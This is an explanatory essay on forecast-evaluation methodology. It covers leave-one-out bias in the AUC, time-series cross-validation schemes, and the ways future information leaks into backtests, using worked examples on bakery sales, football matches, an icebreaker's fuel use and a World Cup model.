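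Holding out more outcomes at a time reduces this bias. With four held out, the dummy's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.76 when "yes" and "no" were equally common, but only to 0.88 when one answer made up 90% of the data. With 100 held out, it averaged 0.55, still clearly above 0.5. However, Austin and colleagues used independent outcomes, whereas matches at one tournament share conditions. If the outcomes of any two matches in a 50-match tournament correlate at 0.05, each match's outcome correlates with the training mean at about −0.26, compared with −0.14 for 50 independent matches. Holding out real events is therefore more prone to this bias than holding out random sets of the same size.

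On real data, the effect of correcting the bias ranges from large to very small. Austin and colleagues took 49 public data sets, cut each to 50 cases and fitted penalised logistic regressions. The median AUC was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 after they corrected for the bias. Several data sets had an AUC of zero before the correction, and none was below 0.4 after it. The bias should be largest with small samples and a penalised model, as in this test. When they repeated four analyses based on published medical studies, the gains were between 0.005 and 0.021, which would hardly change how those models are judged.

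### Rebalancing the training data

For each held-out case, the correction also removes from the training set one randomly chosen case with the opposite outcome. Suppose 20 of 50 outcomes are "yes". Holding out a "yes" leaves 19 "yes" and 30 "no", so the forecaster drops a "no". Holding out a "no" leaves 20 "yes" and 29 "no", so the forecaster drops a "yes". Every fold then trains on 19 "yes" and 29 "no", and the training mean no longer depends on the held-out outcome. On random data, the correction lowered the dummy model's AUC to 0.50 and raised logistic regression's to about the same value.

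For a quantity such as rainfall, an exact match may not exist. Austin and colleagues drop the case that brings the training mean closest to the overall mean without passing it, since passing it could inflate the score. The benefit is smaller, with the median R² on random data rising from −0.016 to −0.009. They take zero as the correct value, but a model fitted to noise forecasts slightly worse than the true mean, so part of that shortfall is probably real.

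Rebalancing whole events discards a lot of training data. In an earlier version of the paper, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) describe the simplest extension, which drops one opposite case for every case held out. For the five tournaments, every fold would train on 30 matches instead of 40. Both teams scored in 10 of those 30, so the training mean would be 0.33 instead of roughly 0.40. They also describe a version that drops fewer cases by controlling the mix of outcomes in each held-out set, but nobody can control the mix of results at a tournament.

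A simpler approach, which Parker and colleagues recommend for folds in general, is to calculate the AUC within each tournament and average the results. Each forecast is then compared only with others from the same fitted model, so the training-mean forecast gets exactly 0.5. The average is a narrower measure because it does not reflect how well a model predicts which tournaments will have more goals. It can be calculated only if every tournament has both kinds of outcome.

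A fold with only one outcome has nothing to rank, so the forecaster can instead hold out one "yes" and one "no" together, check which gets the higher forecast, and repeat this for every such pair. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* (2014) found this method unbiased on two clinical data sets where ordinary leave-one-out was biased. With 50 "yes" and 50 "no" outcomes, the pairwise method takes 2,500 fits, compared with 100 for ordinary leave-one-out.

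The seemingly easier fix of subtracting each fold's training mean from its forecasts can make a useless model look good. For example, a model that copies the outcome of the most similar training case forecasts only 0 or 1. Among the held-out cases with a forecast of 0, each "yes" has a slightly lower training mean than each "no", so the subtraction ranks every "yes" above every "no". In the 2024 simulations, a similar adjustment gave this model AUCs above 0.8 on random data when one outcome was rare.

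### The effect on choosing a penalty

Many models use regularisation, a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero to stop the model fitting noise. A heavier penalty brings the forecasts closer to the training mean, which lowers the pooled AUC even if the forecasts are no worse. On random data, Austin and colleagues found an AUC of zero at every heavy penalty they tried and 0.48 at the lightest. A forecaster who chose the penalty by pooled AUC would therefore choose the lightest one.

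The same thing happened with data from real patients. For a model of complications from cancer immunotherapy, ordinary leave-one-out gave its best AUC, 0.817, with penalties between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². After rebalancing, the best AUC was 0.845, with penalties between 10² and 10⁵, at least 10,000 times larger. This shift in the penalty matters more than a slightly pessimistic score, because it would lead the forecaster to use the wrong model.

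### The reply from users of leave-one-out

The case against leave-one-out is much weaker for scores that grade each forecast separately. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*, simulated data sets of 50 or 100 cases and compared each test score with the model's score on 100,000 new cases. Leave-one-out gave nearly unbiased estimates of the squared error of probabilities. Its estimates of the AUC were too low by as much as 0.274 with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and by only about a quarter as much in the same setting without a penalty.

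In *Recent paper*, a thread on the forum of the statistical software Stan, a user asked the developers of its leave-one-out package, loo, what the Austin study implied for their estimates. The respondent wrote that the problem had long been known and is smaller for smooth scores such as the log score. Two models tested on the same data are likely to have similar biases, so the bias in their difference is smaller still. From experience rather than extensive simulation, the respondent judged that uncertainty in the comparison is much larger than the remaining bias, but accepted that balancing may help for AUC or classification accuracy.

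This seems right for the log score, but the argument about differences does not apply to the AUC. In Geroldinger and colleagues' simulations, the bias in the AUC depended heavily on the penalty, so it would not cancel when comparing a penalised model with an unpenalised one.

Accuracy, the share of correct picks, is a borderline case. Suppose a model predicts 100 play-offs between evenly matched teams by picking whichever side, home or away, won more often in the training data. If the home side won exactly 50, holding out a home win leaves 49 home wins and 50 away wins, so the model picks the away side and is wrong. The reverse happens when an away win is held out, so the model is wrong all 100 times. Over many such records, leave-one-out accuracy still averages 50%, the model's true accuracy, because the roughly 8% of records that are exact ties score zero and the others average 54%. But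 a forecaster has only one record, and if it is a tie, there are no others to offset the error.

### Why a forward test is different

Leave-one-out creates the correlation of −1 because the total of the outcomes is fixed, so holding out a higher outcome leaves a lower training mean. Expanding-window and rolling-window tests calculate each training mean from earlier outcomes only, so the next outcome doesn't affect it. If outcomes are independent, a high one is equally likely after a high or a low training mean. If they drift, the correlation can even be strongly positive. For the baker's fairs 4 to 8, sales have a correlation of 0.88 with the expanding-window forecasts and −1 with the leave-one-out forecasts.

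A short forward test can still give a misleading correlation between forecasts and outcomes, because each outcome joins the training data for later forecasts. For example, a model might forecast the second of three independent outcomes from the first, and the third from the average of the first two. The correlation is +1 if the three outcomes rise or fall in order, which happens one time in three, and −1 otherwise. This bias fades as the number of forecasts grows, whereas under leave-one-out the training mean's correlation with the held-out outcome stays at −1 however long the record is. In either kind of test, averaging a score for each outcome is safer when there are few forecasts.

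## When cross-validation that ignores time order is valid

Forward tests use data inefficiently. If the baker has 200 days of sales and starts forecasting after day 100, the first 100 days are never used for testing, and the first model trains on half as much data as the one the baker will use tomorrow. Ten-fold cross-validation tests on all 200 days and trains each model on 180 of them, but most of the models train on days that come after the ones they forecast. This does little harm if the series is stationary and the model is of the right kind, and the forecaster gets a more precise score from the same data.

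### Shuffled folds, blocked folds and gaps

Shuffled K-fold cross-validation assigns rows to K folds at random, where a row is one forecast's inputs together with its outcome. The forecaster has to build the rows before shuffling (Doll, Liesch and colleagues, 2026, *Validation strategies for deep learning-based groundwater level time series prediction*). Otherwise, an input such as "yesterday's sales" would come from some other day. With 200 daily rows and ten folds, about 99% of the held-out days have at least one neighbouring day in the training data.

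Blocked cross-validation divides the data into folds of consecutive days without shuffling them. The first fold is days 1 to 20, the second is days 21 to 40, and so on. Day 30 is then at least ten days from any training day, and only days near the edge of a block are close to training days. The models still train on data from after the test period, except when the last fold is held out.

Leaving a gap on each side of the test data keeps the observations next to it out of training. Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation in 1994, which holds out one observation for testing and also drops a fixed number on each side of it. Racine extended this in 2000 to hv-block cross-validation, in which the test set is a block. If g is the number of observations dropped on each side (h already stands for the horizon here) and the test block has v observations on each side of a central one,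 a model trains on n − 2v − 2g − 1 of the n observations. For n = 200, v = 10 and g = 5, the test block has 21 days, the gaps take up 10, and 169 remain for training.

Combining a gap with shuffled folds removes much more training data. If the baker holds out 20 scattered days and drops the five days on either side of each, only about 60 of the 200 days are left for training. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2020) include this variant in their comparison and warn that it may leave the model underfitted.

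López de Prado's 2018 textbook popularised the terms used in finance for gaps between training and test data. Purging drops training rows whose outcomes overlap in time with a test outcome. An embargo also drops some rows just after the test block, where the inputs may still reflect what happened during the test period.

### Overlapping horizons

Suppose that every evening the baker orders flour for the next three days, and so forecasts total sales over those days. The test row is the forecast made on the evening of day 10.

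| Forecast origin | Days in the outcome | Days shared with the test row |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8, 9, 10 | none |
| 8 | 9, 10, 11 | 11 |
| 9 | 10, 11, 12 | 11, 12 |
| **10 (test)** | **11, 12, 13** | |
| 11 | 12, 13, 14 | 12, 13 |
| 12 | 13, 14, 15 | 13 |
| 13 | 14, 15, 16 | none |

If daily sales are independent with variance σ², no forecast of a three-day total can have an expected squared error below 3σ². But a model that averages the outcomes of the rows for days 9 and 11 has an expected squared error of only σ² on the test row for day 10, because each of those outcomes shares two of its three days with the test outcome. Any flexible model that takes the date as an input can do something similar, and in a shuffled test it would seem to predict sales that are unpredictable.

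To prevent this, the baker has to drop two rows on each side of the test row, or h − 1 rows for an outcome that covers h periods. Before the test row, this gap only removes rows whose outcomes the baker would not yet know, since on the evening of day 10 the latest known three-day total is the one forecast on day 7. After the test row, a longer gap may be needed. If the inputs are the last two days' sales, the rows for days 13 and 14 still include day 13's sales, which are part of the test outcome. To remove every such row, the baker has to drop h + p − 1 rows after the test row, or four in this example, where p is the number of past days among the inputs.

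Forecasts of a single day have the same problem if the horizon is longer than one day. A forecast made on day 10 for day 13 and one made on day 11 for day 14 predict different outcomes, but a surprise on day 12 that carries over into later sales affects both errors. In *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, Hansen (2010) found that leave-one-out cross-validation gives a biased estimate of the error of multi-step linear forecasts for a related reason.

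When the concern is autocorrelation rather than shared outcomes, the gap depends on how quickly the correlation fades. If sales on successive days correlate at 0.8 and earlier days add no information, the correlation falls below 0.1 after 11 days, so the baker would need a gap of about ten days. But a gap that long makes sense only after the test block, because the baker has today's sales when forecasting tomorrow's. Removing the ten days before each test block would make the test harder than the real forecasting task.

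### Why an autoregression can survive shuffling

A purely autoregressive model forecasts the next value using only a fixed number of previous values. In *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) argue that ordinary shuffled K-fold cross-validation is valid for these models if their errors are uncorrelated.

To see why, write each outcome as yₜ = μₜ + εₜ, where μₜ is the best possible forecast from the past and εₜ is the error that remains. Let mₜ be the forecast from a model fitted without row t. Its squared error is

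(yₜ − mₜ)² = εₜ² + (μₜ − mₜ)² + 2εₜ(μₜ − mₜ)

The first term is noise that no forecast can remove. The second is the error due to the model's imperfections, which the test should measure. The third has to average zero. If the training rows around day t contain information about εₜ, a flexible model's forecast mₜ will shift towards the actual outcome. The third term will then be negative on average, and the score will be too low.

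An autoregression can make little use of the days on both sides of a held-out day. Suppose the baker forecasts each day's sales from the previous day's and holds out Tuesday. Tuesday's sales remain in the training data as the input for Wednesday, but the model forecasts Tuesday from Monday's sales alone, so the other rows affect the forecast only through the fitted coefficients. If the errors are uncorrelated, Monday's and Wednesday's errors don't help predict Tuesday's. With a day-to-day correlation of 0.8, the shuffled test should therefore give an error close to the correct 36% of the variance of sales, rather than the 22% possible for a method that uses both neighbours.

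A model's errors are uncorrelated only if it includes enough lags. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, states the condition as the inclusion of all relevant lags. Extra lags do not violate it. Bergmeir and colleagues point out that the condition holds when a model contains a more appropriate one as a special case, which they consider common in machine learning. The shuffled test can then detect overfitting.

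The plain average is an extreme case, an autoregression with no lags. Suppose the baker has 20 days of sales, with a correlation of 0.8 between one day and the next, and uses their average to forecast the next day's sales. The expected squared error is 0.72 times the variance of sales in a leave-one-out test, but 0.96 times the variance when forecasting the next day. The test understates the error by a quarter because the days around each held-out day have similar sales, which pull the average towards that day's value. If daily sales were independent, both errors would be about 1.05 times the variance.

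### Checking the condition

The forecaster can look for leftover autocorrelation in the held-out errors. Caceres and Hyndman, in *CVar*, document an R function that runs K-fold cross-validation on an autoregressive model and then applies a Ljung–Box test to the errors. The test statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ rₖ²/(n − k)

where rₖ is the autocorrelation of the errors at a lag of k periods. The function adds up the first 24 lags by default. If the errors are uncorrelated, Q should exceed 36.4 only about 5% of the time. A significant result means that the model underfits, and Caceres and Hyndman warn that the cross-validated errors may then be too low and that forecasters should not use them.

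The test is weak on short records. Suppose the errors have an autocorrelation of 0.3 at a lag of one day and none at longer lags. With 200 days, the first lag adds about 18 to Q and the other lags together add about 23 by chance, so the total will probably exceed 36.4. With 60 days, the first lag adds only about 6, and the test will often miss the autocorrelation. This matters because forecasters with short records have the most to gain from cross-validation. They could test fewer lags, which gives each one more weight, or use blocked folds even if the test finds no autocorrelation.

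When Hyndman announced the function in R-bloggers' *Cross validation for time series* (2016), he wrote that the method suits every model whose inputs are past values of the series it forecasts. This holds only if the model also passes the residual test. The condition on inputs also excludes many models, such as regressions on temperature or the date. The errors of these regressions are often autocorrelated because influences they leave out, such as roadworks outside the bakery, last for weeks.

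Models with an internal state do not qualify for this kind of cross-validation either. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of sales and updates it every day. Wednesday's forecast therefore depends on all sales through Tuesday, so there are no self-contained rows to shuffle. To hold out 20 scattered days, the baker must either leave them out of the running estimate, which changes the model, or include them, which lets held-out sales into the inputs. Models with moving-average terms have the same problem, as do recurrent neural networks unless the forecaster restarts the network for each row and feeds it a fixed-length window of past values.

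### An objection to the proof

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes the result even for a correctly specified autoregression, because the third term in the squared error does not average exactly zero. If Tuesday's sales are unusually high, they raise sales on Wednesday and Thursday, and those days' rows are used to fit the coefficients. The forecast for Tuesday therefore depends slightly on Tuesday's own error. Lusompa argues that Bergmeir and colleagues assume the third term away and analyse a different part of the error.

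The mathematical point is sound, but Lusompa does not calculate how large the bias is. It seems to be very small in the counterexample, a series that depends only on its previous value. Expanding the fitted coefficient in powers of 1/n shows that the part of the bias proportional to 1/n cancels, leaving a remainder proportional to 1/n². The extra forecast error from estimating the coefficient, which the test has to measure, is proportional to 1/n. The baker could probably ignore the bias with a few hundred observations, but it might matter with twenty, and since it can differ between candidate models, it might also change which one is chosen. Lusompa suggests blocked methods, including the one by Burman, Chow and Nolan, for anyone concerned about the bias.

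### What simulations show

Bergmeir and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated data. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, they simulated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes. Shuffled K-fold estimated the models' true error more accurately than a single holdout at the end of the series when the model was correctly specified. It was also more accurate than shuffled folds with neighbouring rows removed. *On the use of cross validation for time series predictor evaluation* (Bergmeir and Benítez, 2012) had also found no practical harm from shuffling, though it recommended blocked folds.

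Part of this advantage comes from averaging more errors, not from how the method treats time order. A forward test on the last 30% of 200 values averages 60 errors, while cross-validation averages about 200. If the errors are independent, this difference alone makes the standard error of the forward test's score about 1.8 times as large. Cerqueira and colleagues objected that the comparison favoured cross-validation because it gave the forward test only one test period.

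They repeated the experiment with more forward methods. On the first process, in which each value depends on the previous three, forward tests on successive blocks with a gap before each test block gave the most accurate estimates. Forward holdouts at ten random origins also beat shuffled K-fold. On the second, a moving-average process, blocked folds with gaps did best. On the third, a monthly series with a seasonal lag of twelve, all the methods did about equally well. The models in this experiment had only five lags, so they could not represent the seasonal pattern directly and violated the condition in the proof. Overall, cross-validation had a clear advantage over a single holdout but not over a forward test with several origins.

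### A comparison on 174 real series

Cerqueira and colleagues then turned to real data. They collected 174 series from fields such as finance, energy and meteorology, mostly hourly or daily, with at least 500 observations each. A statistical test classified 97 as stationary and 77 as non-stationary. For each series they proceeded as follows:

1. Set aside the last 30% of the observations.
2. Use each of 11 test methods on the first 70% to estimate a model's root mean squared error.
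3. Refit the model to all of the first 70% and measure its actual error on the last 30%.
4. Rank the methods by the absolute difference between estimate and actual error.

They did this for a random forest, a penalised linear regression and a method that fits linear models to subsets of the data defined by rules. All three used only past values of the series as inputs. The three methods gave broadly similar results, and the main results are for the rule-based one.

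On the stationary series, blocked folds gave the best estimates, with or without a gap. Shuffled folds, with or without neighbours removed, gave the worst of all the methods and tended to understate the error. This is hard to reconcile with the simulations. One explanation is that many of the models left some autocorrelation in their errors, as models of real series usually do. Another is that a series can pass a test of stationarity and still drift slowly. Cerqueira and colleagues do not report residual tests, so we cannot tell which explanation applies, but under either one, using blocks improves the estimates and has almost no drawback. They also cite an earlier study of Twitter posts in which shuffled folds were significantly worse than blocked ones, while the best cross-validation and forward methods did about equally well.

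On the non-stationary series, repeated forward holdout performed best, blocked folds came second and shuffled folds were again last. Repeated forward holdout picks ten origins at random, and for each one trains on a stretch equal to 60% of the available data and tests on the next 10%. It may have done well partly because every test period falls in the last 40% of the data, since each origin must have 60% of the data before it. Blocked folds test all parts of the record equally, including the early part, which in a drifting series resembles the future least.

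Among the methods that move forward one block at a time, a growing training set gave better error estimates than a sliding one. The methods had to estimate the error of a model fitted to the whole of the first 70% of the data, and a growing training set comes much closer to that than a sliding set that keeps only the latest block. The result is therefore not evidence that old data improve forecasts. Adding a gap between the training and test data did not help the growing version, which fits the earlier point that removing data just before the test makes the test harder than the real task.

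The rankings also varied a great deal from one series to the next, and no method was reliably the best. For 90 of the series, Cerqueira and colleagues increased the data available to the test methods from 100 observations to 900, but the order of the methods stayed about the same.

Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models in this comparison did not handle non-stationarity. A forecaster with a steadily rising series would normally remove the trend first or forecast the change from one day to the next (differencing). Without such a step, some models, such as tree-based ones, will fail as soon as the series moves beyond its old range, and a test can be judged only on how well it predicts that failure. After differencing, many of the 77 series might have been close to stationary, and blocked folds might have done best on them as well.

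This is a fair criticism of the conclusion that non-stationary series need forward tests, but it depends on the forecaster knowing that the adjustment worked. If it did, blocked and forward tests should give similar scores. If it didn't, the forward test is more likely to reveal the problem, because blocked folds train the model on data from both before and after most test periods. The forecaster can therefore check the adjustment with little extra work by comparing the two scores.

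A newer study by Doll and colleagues found that blocked folds are useful in a wider range of cases. They used two kinds of neural network to forecast groundwater levels at 100 wells in the German state of Brandenburg, some with stationary levels and some without. The networks used only weather data as inputs, not past groundwater levels, so the autoregressive argument does not apply. Even so, blocked folds gave more representative estimates of the error on unseen data than repeated forward holdouts did, and a single holdout gave the most uncertain estimates. Doll and colleagues explain that a single holdout is risky when an exceptional period, such as a run of very dry years, falls entirely inside or outside the test data. Blocked folds test every period once. The link between rainfall and groundwater is physical, so it may be stable even where groundwater levels are not, which would make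 later years acceptable for training a model that is tested on earlier ones.

### Fuel consumption measured every second

Shuffling does the most damage when observations are very close together in time. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) studied a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker whose sensors recorded fuel use and sailing conditions once a second. After removing manoeuvres and faulty readings, they had about 3.9 million records from August 2024 to June 2025. Their models estimated fuel use from speed, draft (how deep the ship sits in the water), wind and waves, but not from past fuel use.

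With a random split of 80% for training and 20% for testing, about 96% of the test records have a training record from one second before or after, apart from breaks in the data. The table compares this split with one that trains on the earliest 80% of the records and tests on the latest 20%. Errors are root mean squared errors in litres per hour, and a higher R² is better.

| Model | Random split: error | R² | Chronological split: error | R² |
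|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 77.2 | 0.80 | 65.0 | 0.84 |
| Random forest | 17.4 | 0.99 | 187.8 | −0.36 |
| XGBoost | 23.1 | 0.98 | 169.0 | −0.10 |

With the random split, the random forest's error was less than a quarter of ridge regression's. In the chronological test, its error was nearly three times ridge regression's, and worse than always forecasting the test period's average. Repeating the random split ten times did not reveal the problem, because each model's error varied by less than 0.1 litres per hour between repetitions.

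Chittamuru and colleagues then tuned the models using three kinds of folds. For sequential folds, they held out each of five blocks in turn and trained on both earlier and later data. For forward folds, they trained only on earlier data, in an expanding window. For the third kind, they cut the record into three separate blocks, then trained on the first 90% of each block and tested on the rest. After tuning, they refitted every model to the full training data and tested it on the same final period. Each cell gives the average error across the folds, followed by the error in the final period.

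| Folds | Ridge regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 98.2 → 65.1 | 110.6 → 113.6 | 104.2 → 161.4 |
| Forward | 109.8 → 65.1 | 113.7 → 127.9 | 109.8 → 90.0 |
| Three separate blocks | 157.0 → 65.1 | 82.9 → 114.3 | 72.8 → 131.9 |

Sequential folds still let the models train on the future, but the random forest's error was 111 litres per hour, compared with 17 under the random split and 114 under forward folds. The comparison is not exact, since the models in the random split had default settings. But it suggests that the random split's error was misleadingly low almost entirely because the models were trained and tested on records a few seconds apart, and very little because they were trained on later months.

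None of the three schemes predicted the errors in the final period well. With sequential and forward folds, the three models looked about equally good, but ridge regression was far better in the final period. With the separate blocks, XGBoost ranked first and ridge regression last. Forward folds led to much better settings than sequential folds for XGBoost but worse settings for the random forest, so the study gives no clear reason to prefer either for tuning.

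The final period was also unusual. The ship's draft stayed at 5.995 metres throughout, although it had varied in the training data. Draft was also one of the inputs the tree-based models relied on most. Ridge regression did better in this period than in the random split, which suggests that the period was easy for a linear model to predict. Chittamuru and colleagues acknowledge that data from more ships and seasons might narrow or reverse ridge regression's lead.

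A ship's draft changes only in port, so training and test data can share the same loading even when a gap of a few minutes or hours separates them. For testing forecasts of fuel use on the next voyage, it is better to hold out whole voyages, just as it is better to hold out whole tournaments in football.

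## Finding future information hidden in the inputs

A test in strict time order controls which rows the forecaster fits the model to, but not what those rows contain. Suppose the baker forecasts tomorrow's sales from "this week's average", and the software calculates that average from Monday to Sunday. In the backtest, Wednesday evening's forecast of Thursday's sales will then use an average that includes Thursday's sales, even if the training and test data are split correctly.

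Outsiders can rarely see this kind of leakage. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that forward tests keep adding test outcomes to the training data, which makes it impractical to separate the training and testing code, so users often have to trust the software to handle this correctly.

### Preparing the whole series at once

Forecasters usually prepare data before fitting a model, for example by rescaling a series, smoothing it or separating it into slow and fast components. If they do this to the whole record before dividing it into training and test periods, later values affect earlier inputs.

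Rescaling is harmless in an ordinary least-squares regression with an intercept, which gives the same forecasts whatever constants the forecaster subtracts from the inputs or divides them by. The constants matter for models that pull their forecasts towards zero. Suppose the baker subtracts the mean of all eight fairs, 13 dozen, and then uses a model that forecasts roughly zero on the rescaled data. That amounts to forecasting 13 dozen every time, which has a mean squared error of 6.20 on fairs 4 to 8, compared with 13.83 for the expanding mean. The error is more than halved because the baker used a mean that nobody could have calculated before fair 8.

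Smoothing can do much more damage. Suppose daily sales are independent, with a known mean and a variance of 1. No forecast of tomorrow's sales can then have an expected squared error below 1. The baker smooths the record with a centred three-day mean, which replaces each day's sales with the average of that day, the day before and the day after. Today's smoothed value therefore includes a third of tomorrow's sales. The table gives the expected squared error of the best linear forecast from each set of inputs.

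| Inputs | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| None (forecast the mean) | 1.00 |
| Today's smoothed value | 0.67 |
| Today's and yesterday's smoothed values | 0.40 |
| Today's smoothed value, plus actual sales today and yesterday | 0 |

In the last row, the model can calculate tomorrow's exact sales by multiplying the smoothed value by three and subtracting the two days' sales it already knows. A forecaster who saw only the scores might conclude smoothing had removed noise and revealed a pattern.

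Wavelet and mode decompositions are more elaborate versions of the same operation. A wavelet decomposition separates slow from fast movements using weighted averages of neighbouring values. Empirical mode decomposition draws one curve through the peaks and another through the troughs, subtracts the midline between them, and repeats. In their usual forms, both use values from before and after each date, so tomorrow's observation changes today's components. Hydrologists and wind forecasters often use these components as model inputs, or forecast each one separately and add up the results. Hewamalage and colleagues list decomposition, smoothing and rescaling among the steps that leak future information when applied before the split. They add that summary features of a series, such as its estimated trend strength, can also leak future information if they change over time.

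Smoothing the training data and the test data separately is not enough. Suppose the baker smooths only the training days, fits the model and then uses it tonight. Each smoothed training value contains a third of the next day's sales, and the model's best coefficient on these values is 1. Tonight, tomorrow's sales are missing, so the software averages only yesterday's and today's. The expected squared error is then 1.50, which is worse than ignoring the input. A test set up this way doesn't leak, because its test inputs contain no future sales, but it evaluates a model fitted to information that won't be available when the model is used.

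The fix is to calculate every input, in both training and test rows, using only data up to that row's date. For smoothing, this means averaging each day with the two days before it. For a decomposition, it means rerunning the procedure at each date and keeping only the latest values. With 1,000 rows, that takes 1,000 decompositions instead of one, and Hewamalage and colleagues acknowledge that recalculating features can take a lot of computation. The latest values are also the least reliable, because there are no later data to help estimate them, but a model trained on them at least learns how much weight to give them.

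Filling in missing values can cause the same problem. If the till failed on Tuesday, the baker might fill the gap with the average of Monday's and Wednesday's sales. That is fine for a sales report, but if the baker then uses Tuesday's figure to forecast Wednesday's sales, the input already includes half of Wednesday's sales.

Kapoor and Narayanan found a leak of this kind in research on civil war. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), they re-examined studies in which complex machine-learning models had seemed to forecast the outbreak of civil war better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. All four studies that had reported a clear advantage for the complex models had leakage, and after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it,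 those models did not substantially outperform logistic regression.

The same paper collects reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. It sorts the errors into eight types, including preparing training and test data together, using inputs that a real forecaster would not have, and testing on data from before the training period. The count includes only errors that someone looked for and found, so it doesn't give the share of all papers with leakage. The civil-war result is more informative for a reader of forecasts because the leaks changed the ranking of the models as well as their scores. They favoured flexible models, which can exploit a faint trace of the outcome.

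### Figures that were revised later

Even an input calculated only from data for earlier dates can contain later information if those data have since been revised. In January 2009, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. By July 2011, it had revised the estimate to 8.9%. A backtest that uses today's figures to forecast from early 2009 therefore gives the model much better information about the recession than any forecaster had at the time.

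The baker has a small version of this problem. Suppose daily sales have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next. The count at closing time has an error with half the standard deviation of sales, and the accountant corrects it a week later. The baker forecasts tomorrow's sales from today's and grades each forecast against the corrected figure.

| Model fitted to | Forecast made from | Expected squared error |
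|---|---|---|
| Corrected figures | Corrected figures (the backtest) | 0.36 |
| Corrected figures | First counts (actual use) | 0.52 |
| First counts | First counts | 0.49 |

The backtest gives an error about 30% too low. Part of the extra error in live use is avoidable. It arises because a model fitted to corrected figures puts too much weight on today's count, with a coefficient of 0.8 when the best coefficient for a first count is 0.64. The baker can avoid this by fitting the model to pairs of a first count and the next day's corrected sales, because the first count is what will be available each evening.

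Revisions can also be consistently upward or downward. During an epidemic, hospitals send in some of their reports late, so the latest days look quieter than they were. Suppose there are 100 admissions every day, and the authorities receive 60% of the reports by the same evening, 85% a day later and all of them after two days. On any evening, the last three daily figures are 100, 85 and 60. A model that extends the latest change would forecast 35 admissions for tomorrow, which is 65 too low. In a backtest on finalised data, all three figures would be 100, and the same model would correctly forecast 100. The backtest would therefore miss an error that the model would make every evening in real use.

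To avoid this, the forecaster needs the data as they stood at each origin. Economists call each dated copy of a series a vintage. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes vintages of the main US economic series going back to 1965, and the Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University stored successive versions of COVID-19 indicators for the same purpose. The forecaster repeats the backtest using only the vintage available at each origin, then compares the result with a backtest on final figures to see how much the revisions matter for that model.

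The forecaster also has to decide which version of the outcome to score forecasts against. The final figure is usually closest to the truth, but the first release may be what a client or a market reacts to. Either can be right, but the forecaster should choose before seeing the scores, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Many series have no stored vintages, so the forecaster can instead leave out observations that were not yet nearly final at each origin. In the hospital example, that means dropping the last two days. This makes the test harder than real use, because the incomplete figures carry some information, but it avoids the larger error of using revised figures that weren't available at the time. Anyone who expects to keep forecasting a series can also start saving dated copies of it now.

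### Inputs with the wrong date

A figure can be final and correctly calculated but dated earlier than it became available. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts one day ahead from statistics for the whole of the current day. Nobody can run it until midnight, so users who work from nine to five will not see the forecast until the next morning, when the day it covers has already begun. The backtest measures the accuracy of a one-day-ahead forecast, but in practice the model makes a same-day forecast.

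Labels for longer periods are even more ambiguous. "June" may refer to the figure for 1 June, the average over the month or the figure for 30 June. A forecast made on 14 June can safely use only the first. The date in the file often records the period a figure describes rather than the day it became available, so it helps to have a column for each.

Future information can also leak between series when a global model is trained on series that cover different periods, because one series may contain another's future. Suppose a chain trains a model on sales from two branches, one with a record that ends in February 2020 and the other with a record that continues through that year. The model can learn from the second branch how the pandemic affected sales in March, and use this to forecast March at the first. Hewamalage and colleagues note that companies' series usually cover the same dates, but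 that those in the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions do not. Cutting every series at the same calendar date prevents the leak and should be done even where it discards usable data.

### A question about a 2026 World Cup forecast

*Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* compares eleven models in a backtest on the 128 matches of the 2018 and 2022 World Cups. Seven of them use each team's current or forecast Elo rating, some with recent form. The other four use the difference between the two teams' ratings in each of six months, so it matters what a month's figure contains. They compress the six differences into one or two numbers that best separate wins, draws and losses. The paper uses two of these four models for 2026. One compresses the history by sliced inverse regression (SIR), which uses differences in average between the three results, and the other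 by sliced average variance estimation (SAVE), which also uses differences in spread.

The first seven models have an RPS between 0.209 and 0.219, and the four with rating histories score between 0.127 and 0.129. With a typical share of draws, giving each outcome an equal chance would score about 0.24. Using six months of ratings lowers that score by nearly half, while using the current rating lowers it by about a tenth. Bookmakers scored 0.197 on the five European championships in Groll and colleagues' study, so a model that uses little more than public ratings and recent goals would be far more accurate than they were.

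The paper states that all inputs come from data "observed strictly before the match date" and that no tournament matches are used in the fitting or the inputs. But it defines the newest of the six ratings as the rating for the calendar month of the match, and it doesn't make clear on which day of the month that rating applies.

If it is the rating at the end of the month, it includes the result. The paper updates ratings after each match by

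R′ = R + κΓ(S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is the score expected from the ratings, κ is 60 for World Cup matches, and Γ increases with the winning margin. If two equal teams meet and one wins by a single goal, the winner gains 30 points and the loser loses 30, so the gap between them grows by 60. It grows by 90 after a two-goal win and stays at zero after a draw. If neither team plays again that month, a model that subtracts last month's gap from this month's can read off the result. In June 2018, every team at the World Cup played at least three matches, so the change would mix several results. That could explain why the models still picked only about 69% of the results correctly and not nearly all of them.

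However, the paper also states that the simplest models use the first of the six monthly differences, and that this difference is the gap in ratings before the match. If the monthly figure really is the pre-match rating, no future information leaks into the inputs, and the improvement comes from the teams' recent rise or decline.

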